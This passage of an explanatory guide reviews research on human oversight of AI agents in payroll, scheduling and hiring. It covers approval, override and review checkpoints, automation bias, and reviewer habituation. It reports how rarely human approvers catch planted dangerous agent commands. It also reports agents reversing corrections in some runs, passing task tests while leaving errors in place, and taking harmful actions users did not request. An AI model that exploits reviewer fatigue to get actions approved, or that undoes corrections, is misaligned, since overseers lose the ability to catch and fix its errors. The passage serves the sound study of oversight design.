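Some of the mistakes had no possible fix, which lowers these rates. Even among mistakes with a fix that the researchers had tested, though, the best model fully recovered only 54% of the time with a repair plan. (This figure leaves out the personal apps, which it didn't attempt.)

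When the specialist tells the agent that the supervisor's pay is wrong, she should also list the steps to fix it: restore the two days, recalculate, pay the difference and tell the supervisor. Then she should check the records herself. In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 attempts that passed the task's own test had left the original error in place, including cases with a duplicate payment. In one test, the researchers' software made the correction for the agent, and the agent reversed it at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

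Dokme and colleagues also looked at when repair became impossible. In the nine cases where they could establish the exact moment, repair became impossible as soon as the mistaken action happened, so even an immediate review afterward would have been too late.

No one acted as a human reviewer in this study. Models played the customers, a model judged the conversations, and the researchers settled unclear cases. The results show how well agents repair errors, but not how well a payroll specialist would find or fix them.

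*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well models diagnose an agent's failures. It used 62 failed runs of back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as calculating compensation for late deliveries. Thirteen models were each given the complete log of a run, told that it had failed, and asked to name one step to change and a replacement action. The researchers restored the shop's records to that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue from there five times. For comparison, they did the same with the agent's original action.

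The best model's changes raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest-scoring model's by 32.3. With only 62 failures, none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. All the diagnosers were models, and a person might do better or worse.

In the comparison runs, the researchers picked a step at random and changed nothing, and the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. If the specialist tests a repair by changing an agent's instructions and rerunning the supervisor's case once, a right answer may just be luck. She should run the case several times with the old instructions and several times with the new ones.

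Correcting one run may not fix the cause of the error. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting the amount at step 40 fixes this customer's refund, but the agent may skip the policy again for the next customer.

Five models also supervised runs live. Before each irreversible action, the model could allow the action or replace it, but it could step in only once per run and didn't know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol improved success by 45.2 points when diagnosing failures afterwards, but by only 30.6 when supervising the same runs live. The three other models that did both jobs showed no clear difference. A model that reviews finished work well therefore won't necessarily be good at approving actions in advance. Again, no person supervised the runs, so the study didn't test whether this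 also holds for payroll staff.

### Dropping approval and restoring it

Suppose the payroll manager still approves every final payment and the employer wants to know whether he can stop. The specialist needs to check the software's drafts before the manager changes them, because the approved payments reflect the work of both the software and the manager. If 3% of the drafts are wrong and the manager catches two-thirds of the errors, a review of the approved payments will find an error rate of 1%. Once he stops approving them, the rate will rise to 3%.

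The employer should set the target before looking at the results. For a target error rate below 1%, 300 drafts with no errors found would be enough if the specialist catches every error, or 427 if she catches 70% of them. If she finds one error, it has to be counted, and even a perfect checker would then need 473 cases to support the claim that the target is met.

An error rate below 1% may still be too high. With 480 leavers a year, it could mean four or five wrong final payments. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the errors and the checks cost. The employer also needs to be able to find and correct those errors within the window.

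The record is evidence only about the kinds of cases it includes. If only four of the 300 drafts were for leavers with loans, the employer could stop requiring approval for ordinary payments but should keep requiring it for those with loan deductions. It should also keep requiring approval for changes to bank details, because 300 genuine requests provide little evidence about a fraud that occurs once in 2,000.

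A workplace can remove approval in stages. The specialist could first review every payment within the correction window, then move to a random sample if she keeps finding no errors.

Some changes should bring approval back because the old record no longer describes the process:

- **A new model.** In Canale and Soulis' tests, one model produced 21 repeatable failures on 20 compensation tasks. A stronger model attempted those tasks and 50 more, and had no failures that met the same standard. An employer that switches models could see a change that large in either direction.
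- **A new rule.** If the company changes how much holiday people can carry over, hundreds of correct calculations under the old policy don't show that the software applies the new one correctly.
- **A new data source.** The software may calculate perfectly from a leave system that records half-days differently.

A fault in the existing data should have the same effect. International Business Times' *Workday Down?* describes an outage at Workday, a large provider of HR and payroll software, in which backup systems unexpectedly connected to live databases and left some data "in an inconsistent state". An affected employer should hold final payments until someone has compared leave balances with a copy made before the fault.

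The payroll team may not hear that a supplier has updated its model. It is safer for the software to compare the current versions of the model, rules and data sources with those in the review record, and to hold payments if any differ.

The employer doesn't always have to wait another eight months before dropping approval again. It can run the new version on the 300 old cases, without sending any money, and compare the results with the answers the specialist has already verified. If the policy has changed, the specialist will have to work out new answers first. Old cases also can't test a situation that has never come up, so the manager should keep approving payments until the specialist has checked some new leavers' cases.

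## How an override checkpoint works

Some work changes too often for approval and takes effect too soon for a monthly review. Shift rotas, for example, change all week as people fall ill and swap shifts. If every change had to wait for a manager, staff might not know when they were working, and by the following month's review they would already have worked the shifts.

Suppose the supervisor's old warehouse lets its scheduling software publish the rota by default, but the shift manager can step in. Every Thursday the software drafts the next week's shifts for sixty people, and at five o'clock it texts them their hours. This week it has given a packer a shift that starts at 6 a.m. on Tuesday. She has swapped shifts with a colleague and will work until 11 p.m. on Monday, but the swap is in a shared calendar that the software doesn't read. The company requires eleven hours' rest between shifts,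 but she would get only seven.

### Four powers over one wrong shift

If the manager spots the problem at four o'clock on Thursday, she may not know how many other swaps the software has missed. She can pause the whole process while she finds out. No texts go out, so nobody receives a wrong shift, but sixty people wait for their hours and the mistake stays in the draft. If she restarts the software without correcting the draft, the software still texts the packer the wrong shift. Pausing an AI agent can also leave a job half done, for example if the agent has taken someone off Monday's rota but not yet added him to Tuesday's.

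If she knows that only the packer's shift is wrong, she can cancel that one action while it is still in the queue, and the other 59 texts will go out on time. She has to cancel the shift as well as the text, which leaves Tuesday one packer short. If she cancels only the text, the packer will stay on Tuesday's rota without knowing it, and the software may mark the packer absent.

The manager can fill the gap by replacing the output and giving the shift to someone else. Her change can cause a new problem, such as leaving Wednesday without its only trained forklift driver. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) notes that coordinators who change a computed schedule by hand may not know how the change affects other parts of it. The software should therefore run the same checks on her change as on its own draft, including the check for rest.

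If nobody notices until Friday, the text has already gone out and the manager has to reverse a completed action. She can take the packer off Tuesday's rota and text her again, but this works only if the packer reads the second message. The packer may already have paid for childcare. Once the packer has worked the shift on seven hours' rest, the manager can give her time off later but can't undo the tiredness or any accident it caused.

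| Power | When the manager can use it | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the process | Any time while it is running | Find and correct the mistake, then restart |
| Cancel a queued action | Before the software carries it out | Fill the gap it leaves |
| Replace one output | Before anyone relies on the original, or together with a reversal | Check what else the replacement affects |
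| Reverse a completed action | Until the correction window closes | Tell everyone who acted on it, and make up for any harm that remains |

A product with an "override" button may offer only one of these powers. An employer can also give them to different people. A team leader might be allowed to pause the rota, which changes nobody's shift, while only the manager can replace a shift. In payroll, a replaced payment still needs a second person's approval, like any other correction.

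### What override depends on

Override works only if someone notices the mistake in time. An approval request prompts a person to look, but with override a wrong shift can go out before anyone has opened the rota. The packer is most likely to spot this mistake, since she knows when she finishes on Monday. If she reads the text on Thursday evening, the manager has all of Friday to fix it. If the software moves her shift at 9 p.m. on Monday, she has nine hours to get it fixed, and the office may be empty the whole time. Alerts can help, as long as there aren't so many that people stop reading them.

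The person who notices a problem also needs the authority to override the system, or a quick way to reach someone who has it. In the warehouses that *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes, software evaluates workers, who depend heavily on how their managers handle discrepancies in the data it uses. The packer can't change the rota herself, so if her manager is off on Friday, somebody else needs both the permission and the password to do it. Even where the European Union's AI Act already requires an override power, the employer needs to decide who holds it at any given hour, such as 9 p.m.

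The override control also has to work. A manager may press "cancel" in the scheduling software after it has passed texts about a shift to a phone company, which sends them anyway. The software may also remove the shift from the rota but leave it in the payroll system. The employer can find such faults by creating a dummy shift, cancelling it and checking every system that should have changed.

Finally, using the control shouldn't get anyone into trouble. If Tuesday goes badly, the manager can blame the software if she left the rota alone, but people will blame her if she changed it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found signs of a similar incentive among bail judges, using a natural experiment in which they received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.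 Albright argues that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake, which makes it safer to follow. An employer can reduce this pressure by judging an override on what the manager knew when she made it.

A failure at any of these points lets the mistake through. Suppose someone notices 70 of every 100 wrong shifts in time, 90% of those reports reach a person with authority, the control works 95% of the time, and the person is willing to use it in 80% of cases. Only about 48 of the 100 mistakes get stopped. (These numbers are invented, but an employer could estimate its own by planting errors in a test rota.)

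### Reason codes, logs and repeated errors

The manager has corrected Tuesday's shift, but the software still has no access to the shared calendar. If it rebuilds the rota overnight, it may put the packer back on the early shift. The employer therefore has to decide whether an override lasts until the next run, locks this one shift, or changes the rules for all future rotas. Locking the shift is the safest default here, but the lock needs an end date, because a forgotten lock can keep the shift in place after the packer's hours have changed.

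The log should keep the original shift and the replacement, who made the change and when, and what happened afterwards. It should also record a reason. A short list of codes makes reasons easy to count, and each code should point to a different repair:

- "Wrong or missing data" means that someone should connect the swap calendar.
- "Missing rule" means that someone should add one, such as a minimum rest period.
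- "New information" covers things like a sick call an hour ago, and may need no repair.
- "Manager's judgement" needs a sentence of explanation, because it could cover both useful knowledge and favouritism.

*Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (2025), which models how to assign work in financial services, also says that managers who adjust the software's schedule may reveal limits missing from the data, such as a task that a particular analyst can't do. Someone should still check each proposed rule before the software adopts it. Otherwise, if one manager always moved weekend shifts away from his friends, the software would learn to do the same.

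Counting overrides is a poor way to measure how often the software is wrong. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a person who can override a default only a limited number of times. The person should override when the gain today exceeds the value of saving that override for later. Suppose the shift manager has two days left in the week and time to rework one shift. A change would help on half of all days, and is then worth £60 on average, so saving her time for tomorrow is worth £30. If she sees a mistake today that costs £20, she should leave it alone, and the log will show no override.

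In this model, if all the gains double, the value of waiting doubles too, so she overrides exactly as often as before. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions. The rate does change with how uneven the gains are, because if a few mistakes are far worse than the rest, she does better to wait for them. The override rate therefore doesn't measure how much harm the overrides prevented.

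Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. Overrides shifted towards whichever service had recent openings, and they peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing, and the researchers had to reconstruct the default rule from the data. Even so, if overrides at the warehouse halve in December, the employer should check whether managers were too busy to make them before concluding that the software improved.

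### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives figures on how people move from approval to override as they gain experience. It covers Claude Code, which at the time asked permission for each action by default. Users can switch to full auto-approval and interrupt the agent if they don't like what it is doing.

About 20% of sessions used full auto-approval among people with fewer than 50 sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of all turns take 45 seconds or less.

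Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The figures suggest that at least some experienced users still watch. But the news site The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new users. Both readings fit a rise in interruptions from one turn in 20 to about one in 11.

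The two trends also come from all interactive sessions, grouped by users' experience, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are the same people who interrupt. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more input anyway. Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. When Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% were users giving missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help.

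None of this measures safety. If 100 of every 1,000 turns contain a serious mistake and users interrupt 90 turns, they might catch anywhere from none to 90 of the mistakes. To find out, someone would have to count the harmful actions and how many of them users stopped in time. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. That may be right, but Anthropic sells the agent, and the study didn't compare harm with and without such rules.

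The results may also not carry over to HR. Anthropic points out that people can test software before they release it, which makes mistakes easier to catch. A manager can't test beforehand whether the packer will cope with seven hours' rest. In a separate sample of nearly one million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions that an override couldn't undo.

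### Do overrides improve decisions?

When a person stops or changes an output, the replacement may be worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied this in 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could still choose whom to hire.

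The test seems to have been useful. The firms introduced it in different places at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. Turnover mattered to these firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and they had spent the first weeks in paid training.

The researchers then looked at 91,000 people whom 445 managers hired after testing began. For each hire, they counted one exception for every applicant with a better rating whom the manager passed over, then divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each has passed over two greens for a yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is one-third. The average exception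 rate was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher, or roughly ten percentage points, was associated with 6–7% shorter tenure, which is about a week of a typical 99-day stay. The benefit of testing was also smaller where exceptions were more common, at about 26% for a location with an average exception rate and about 9% for one with a rate one standard deviation higher.

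The study didn't experimentally remove any managers' power to overrule the test. Hoffman and colleagues also couldn't see job offers, so if every green applicant turned the job down, hiring a yellow would wrongly look like an exception. The result held when they looked only at groups of applicants with enough greens to fill every job. Greens and yellows who got a job after a manager had first passed them over for a red stayed 12–14% longer than the reds. Greens first passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that might have been chance.

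In the six firms with data on output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions raised it by much. This makes it less likely that managers were accepting shorter tenure in exchange for better workers. The researchers conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. The findings may not apply to skilled jobs or teamwork, where an interview might reveal more than a test does.

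Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when the software itself was wrong. They use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For several months, a fault fed incorrect data into the score, often by reporting zero for something in a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen for 11,802 referrals.

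When the predicted risk was high enough, the software marked a call for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. They investigated 66% of marked calls, but only 57% of those marked in error. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those scored too low and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated.

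The workers still investigated most of the calls with a mistaken mark. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, because the corrected score is only the software's estimate. The study looked back at past decisions, so it can't establish why the workers did well. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it helped that the workers could hear the call and open the original records, which still held the right data. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived, so newer staff might not do as well.

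These two studies don't really conflict, because the hiring managers were overruling a test that worked, often with nothing better to go on, while the call screeners had correct information that the software had lost. The shift manager is in the screeners' position when she knows about the packer's swap, but closer to the hiring managers' if she just has a feeling that Tuesday will be busy. In both studies, though, a person had to decide every case. They test whether people overrule an output wisely once they are looking at it, but someone watching an automatic process might not look.

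Later research has found large differences between people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who could overrule an algorithm's advice on whether to release a defendant before trial. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the study used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate this. It then compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

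About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, their overrides raised the share of defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, though they were no more experienced than the others and overrode about as often. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant on release had been arrested for a violent crime.

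An employer therefore can't assume that its longest-serving manager is the best person to hold the override. It would need to look at results, but a manager who changes only twenty shifts a year may not produce enough of them to judge. Feedback can still help. At the fashion retailer Zara, managers were more likely to override a pricing tool when they had too many recommendations to check, according to IESE Insight. When Zara gave them clearer feedback on the revenue they had achieved, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more.

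Forecasting is closer to scheduling, and the evidence on overriding forecasts is also mixed. People interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) said that managers who adjust forecasts usually do more harm than good, partly because they react to random variation. If a warehouse is short-staffed one Tuesday, for instance, a manager might add a packer every Tuesday after that. But FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study in which managers' overrides improved stocking decisions for parts with volatile demand. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that overrides helped at a large retailer when past data were limited, but could do harm when managers were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

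Even a good override can cause problems for staff. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) examines how store managers can raise productivity by overriding labour-scheduling software, and how inconsistent schedules can make employees late or absent more often. If a manager corrects the rota every day, staff have to keep rearranging their plans.

It is often better to give the software what people know before it decides. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) draws this lesson from a field experiment at a car-parts retailer. It suggests that buyers could choose which products to stock and let the algorithm use their choices to divide the stock between shops. Similarly, the warehouse could connect the swap calendar to the software so that the manager won't need to override this kind of mistake.

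### When override is enough

Override can be the only checkpoint when someone is likely to notice a mistake and can stop it before it does lasting harm, and when any missed mistakes do little harm. The laptop reminders meet these conditions, because anyone who has already returned a laptop will notice the email, and one more reminder does little harm.

Most of the rota meets it too, because people read their own shifts and have several days to object. But the software can check the packer's eleven-hour rest period by itself, so it should block any shift that breaks the rule instead of relying on a tired employee to complain. A change made at 9 p.m. for a 6 a.m. shift also leaves too little time to object, so it should wait for approval from someone on duty and, ideally, for the packer to confirm that she has seen it.

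For a change to someone's bank details, override can only supplement approval. If the power to withdraw an approved change were the only protection, the money would go to the fraudster whenever the employee didn't call.

Override also needs to be combined with review wherever the people affected can't easily spot mistakes. If the software leaves a £6 night-shift supplement off the packer's pay, she may never notice, and the override log will stay empty. Someone has to check a random sample of the shifts that nobody overrode.

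## How many errors people catch when they check

A person checking a case can look straight at an error and miss it. Employers rarely find out how often this happens, because errors that everyone misses go unrecorded. To measure what share of errors a checker catches, someone has to know where the errors are, usually because they planted them.

Two tendencies explain many of the misses. The first, automation bias, is accepting a machine's output without weighing other evidence. Suppose payroll software calculates the warehouse supervisor's final pay with seven days of unused holiday, but her leave record, which the payroll manager has open in another window, shows nine. He shows automation bias if he approves the payment without looking at the record because the software is usually right. This can happen with the first payment he ever checks.

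Habituation, the decline in attention when a person answers many similar requests, takes longer to develop. The manager might read his first twenty bank-detail changes closely and find nothing wrong, but by the two-hundredth he might click "approve" as soon as he recognises the screen. A shorter queue might reduce habituation, but even a well-rested manager can trust a wrong figure.

If the software gets 99% of payments right, a manager who approves everything makes the right decision 99% of the time and saves hours of work, but catches none of the errors.

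An experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and the consultancy BCG, which Inc. Russia describes, comes close to isolating automation bias. Managers checked documents less carefully when they thought an AI agent had written them, and missed errors that they noticed in identical documents credited to a person.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest recent test of people as approvers. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about these requests. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text on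 the screen had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 requests. An automated check stopped 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

In this test, having a person check whatever the software let through would have added little. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

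Anthropic sells the coding agent, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so they may have read less carefully than people whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the automated check stopped in the experiment, which matters because a checker could catch every dangerous command by refusing all commands.

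The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people who saw it at different points. If people who rush also get through more requests, some of the difference may come from their tendency to rush rather than from growing fatigue.

Other experiments have found much higher detection rates. In the test of approval screens described earlier, volunteers stopped between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the screen, but about half the requests they saw were unsafe. Payroll errors are rare, so the manager's work is closer to the Anthropic test in that respect. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so rarity may explain only part of the difference in detection rates.

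Anthropic's figures from ordinary use, such as the 97% approval rate for single requests and the 39% rejection rate for plans mentioned earlier, don't show what share of errors people catch. The company also compared sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

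Users can also stop checking altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about system commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents misusing files, and automatic approval of every action contributed to the misuse in 80 of them. In payroll, an employer can prevent the manager from turning approval off, but the manager can still approve requests without checking them.

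Despite the results of its experiment, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice could still make sense if few changes are high-stakes and the reviewer knows which ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

Anthropic's test covered single sessions, but *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers on public software projects for up to about six months. Each had reviewed at least ten pieces of code written by AI agents, and could approve the code, ask for changes or just comment.

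Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last. When the researchers split each reviewer's record in half, the rise was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. In the second half, 52% of reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often and 20% stayed the same.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than a reasonable increase in trust, because someone who trusted the agents more could still have inspected the code as closely.

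However, better code could produce the same pattern. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, reviewers will approve more of its work and comment less. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

The researchers looked for other signs that the agents had improved. The typical submission didn't get smaller, so easier work probably doesn't explain the rise in approval. Better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike, but a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. Experience and date are hard to separate, though, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. Reviewers may also have learned to give the agents better instructions.

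The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period, from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. These figures don't show whether reviewers had become careless about agents' code or the agents had improved.

The median time between submission and review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time when nobody was looking at the code, so the reviewers may have had longer queues. An employer that measures how long a payment waits for approval would have the same problem, and would need to record how long the manager has the payment open.

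Nobody planted errors in the code, so the study has no detection rate. If the payroll manager's approval rate rises from 90% to 97% over a year, his employer can't tell from that whether the software has improved or he is checking less carefully. To find out, the employer would have to check some of the payments he approved.

### When sending more cases catches fewer errors

Asking a person to check more cases can make the process less safe if their attention runs out. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of agents that work together. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used a simulated reviewer to explore how this could happen.

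Turan took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 83 as needing approval or blocking. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a chosen score to the simulated reviewer. The rest went ahead without review.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, but it tires after a set number of requests. Its detection rate then drops by two percentage points with each new request until it reaches 20%. If it tires after 25 requests, the rate is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. A reviewer sent all 125 actions therefore checks nearly half of them at the 20% rate.

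| Requests before the reviewer tires | Share of actions sent for review at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result depends on the assumption that the reviewer tires in this way. No people took part, and Turan says a human study would have to measure the real decline. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers, and gets no rest.

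Judgements about which actions were risky also varied. Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles, as a stand-in for human reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious role labelled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic role labelled 87 safe. Turan applies the argument only to judgements like these. For questions whose answers can eventually be verified, Turan recommends measuring the person and the software against the correct answers and using whichever does better.

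Final pay usually has a correct amount, but a tired checker can still miss errors. Suppose a large employer makes 200 final payments a month. Its software marks 40 as risky, and these contain ten errors. The other 160 contain four. If the manager checks only the risky payments and catches 80% of their errors, he finds eight. If he checks all 200 and his detection rate falls to 50%, he finds seven. Checking them all would catch more errors only if his detection rate stayed above about 57%.

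These numbers are invented, and a second checker might solve the problem at a cost. But the employer can't assume that checking every payment is the cautious choice without knowing how the manager's detection rate changes as his queue grows.

### Résumés and biased recommendations

People reviewing job applicants show automation bias even without a long queue. Wilson, Sim and colleagues ran an online experiment at the University of Washington with 528 people in the United States, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Each participant considered up to four jobs from a set of 16, ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview.

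Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked that candidate. With three places to fill, participants therefore had to pick more candidates from one racial group than the other.

For the first job, participants saw no AI recommendations. For the others, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated these recommendations so that they could control the bias. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés. For high-status jobs, participants' choices followed the recommendations closely:

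| Recommendations | How often the simulated AI favoured white candidates | Estimated chance that participants picked more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely favoured white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely favoured non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

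The pattern was similar for low-status jobs. Participants resisted slightly when the bias was total, but with moderate bias their choices did not reliably differ from the AI's. Even people who later rated the recommendations as poor tended to follow them in some conditions.

The participants weren't professional recruiters, though many had some experience of hiring. They had little time and no stake in who got the job. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI's recommendation without choosing a weaker candidate. They might have resisted if the AI had preferred someone clearly worse. The résumés all had men's names, so the experiment didn't test for bias against women.

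Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single choice was an error. Picking two white candidates and one Black candidate is reasonable for one job. The bias appears only when that choice is repeated across many jobs, so a recruiter who checks one shortlist at a time may have no error to catch.

In a field study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that professional recruiters corrected some of an AI system's bias. They analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could look at the list or skip it, and then search the database themselves. The system hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

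Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699 across all vacancies, or 0.710 across vacancies where recruiters looked at the list. The candidates recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791, so checking narrowed the gap but left much of it.

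The recruiters' own searches after looking at the list did better, at 0.876. That brought the overall figure for those vacancies to 0.854, compared with 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list. But recruiters chose which lists to skip, often based on the type of job and how hard it seemed to fill, so the list may not have caused the difference. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the companies hired. The ratios measure how equally men and women get contacted, not whether recruiters picked the right people.

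The Danish recruiters had more room to disagree with the software than the people in the Washington experiment. They typically contacted about 20 people per vacancy and could look beyond the software's list. Hiding names may also have helped. An employer that gives a recruiter only five candidates and four minutes shouldn't expect the same result.

Recruiters may not notice how much the software affects them. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of 22 recruiting professionals, found that they believed they had the final say even though AI shaped the information they were judging. If a program's summary of a résumé leaves out a relevant job, a recruiter who is free to decide can still wrongly reject the candidate.

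### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm when the overseers can't catch the errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also argues that the rules legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can defend an algorithm that would be unacceptable on its own by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person may take the blame for a fault that belongs to the agency or the software's supplier.

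Green's argument about governments also applies to employers. Suppose a company knows that a résumé-screening program ranks some groups unfairly, but buys it anyway and promises that a recruiter will review every rejection. The promise makes the purchase easier to defend, but if recruiters behave like the people in the Washington experiment, most of the unfair rejections will stand.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to produce evidence the public can examine that the proposed oversight works, rather than let algorithms run alone. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, similarly call for more impact assessments and for regulation that covers unintentional harm.

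Someone who favours human checks can accept the evidence and still disagree with Green about what people can do. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones, on other people's projects. People might do much better with a short queue, regular practice at finding errors and a few decisions worth their attention. The child-welfare workers described earlier often noticed when a risk score was too low, and they could open the original records.

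### Remedies and the evidence for them

An employer can limit how many cases each person checks per day. Cases above the limit should wait or go to someone else, because any errors in them will be missed if they go through unchecked. The limit also has to leave enough time to finish the checks before payday. The evidence for such a limit is indirect, because Turan's result comes from a simulation and Anthropic didn't report randomly assigning people to shorter and longer sessions. A payroll manager can't use either to decide whether to stop after 20 payments or 60.

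Planting errors on purpose can help measure how many a checker catches. In payroll, for example, a specialist could send the manager a payment with two days of holiday missing, another with a loan deducted twice, and a change of bank details with no phone call recorded. The software has to stop each error from taking effect even if the manager approves it. The manager should know that planted errors exist but not when they will appear, and should learn soon afterwards whether he caught each one.

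A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 has a measured rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60–79%. Planting some errors early in the queue and some late can show whether the reviewer's attention fades, but it takes dozens in each position to detect anything less than a large drop.

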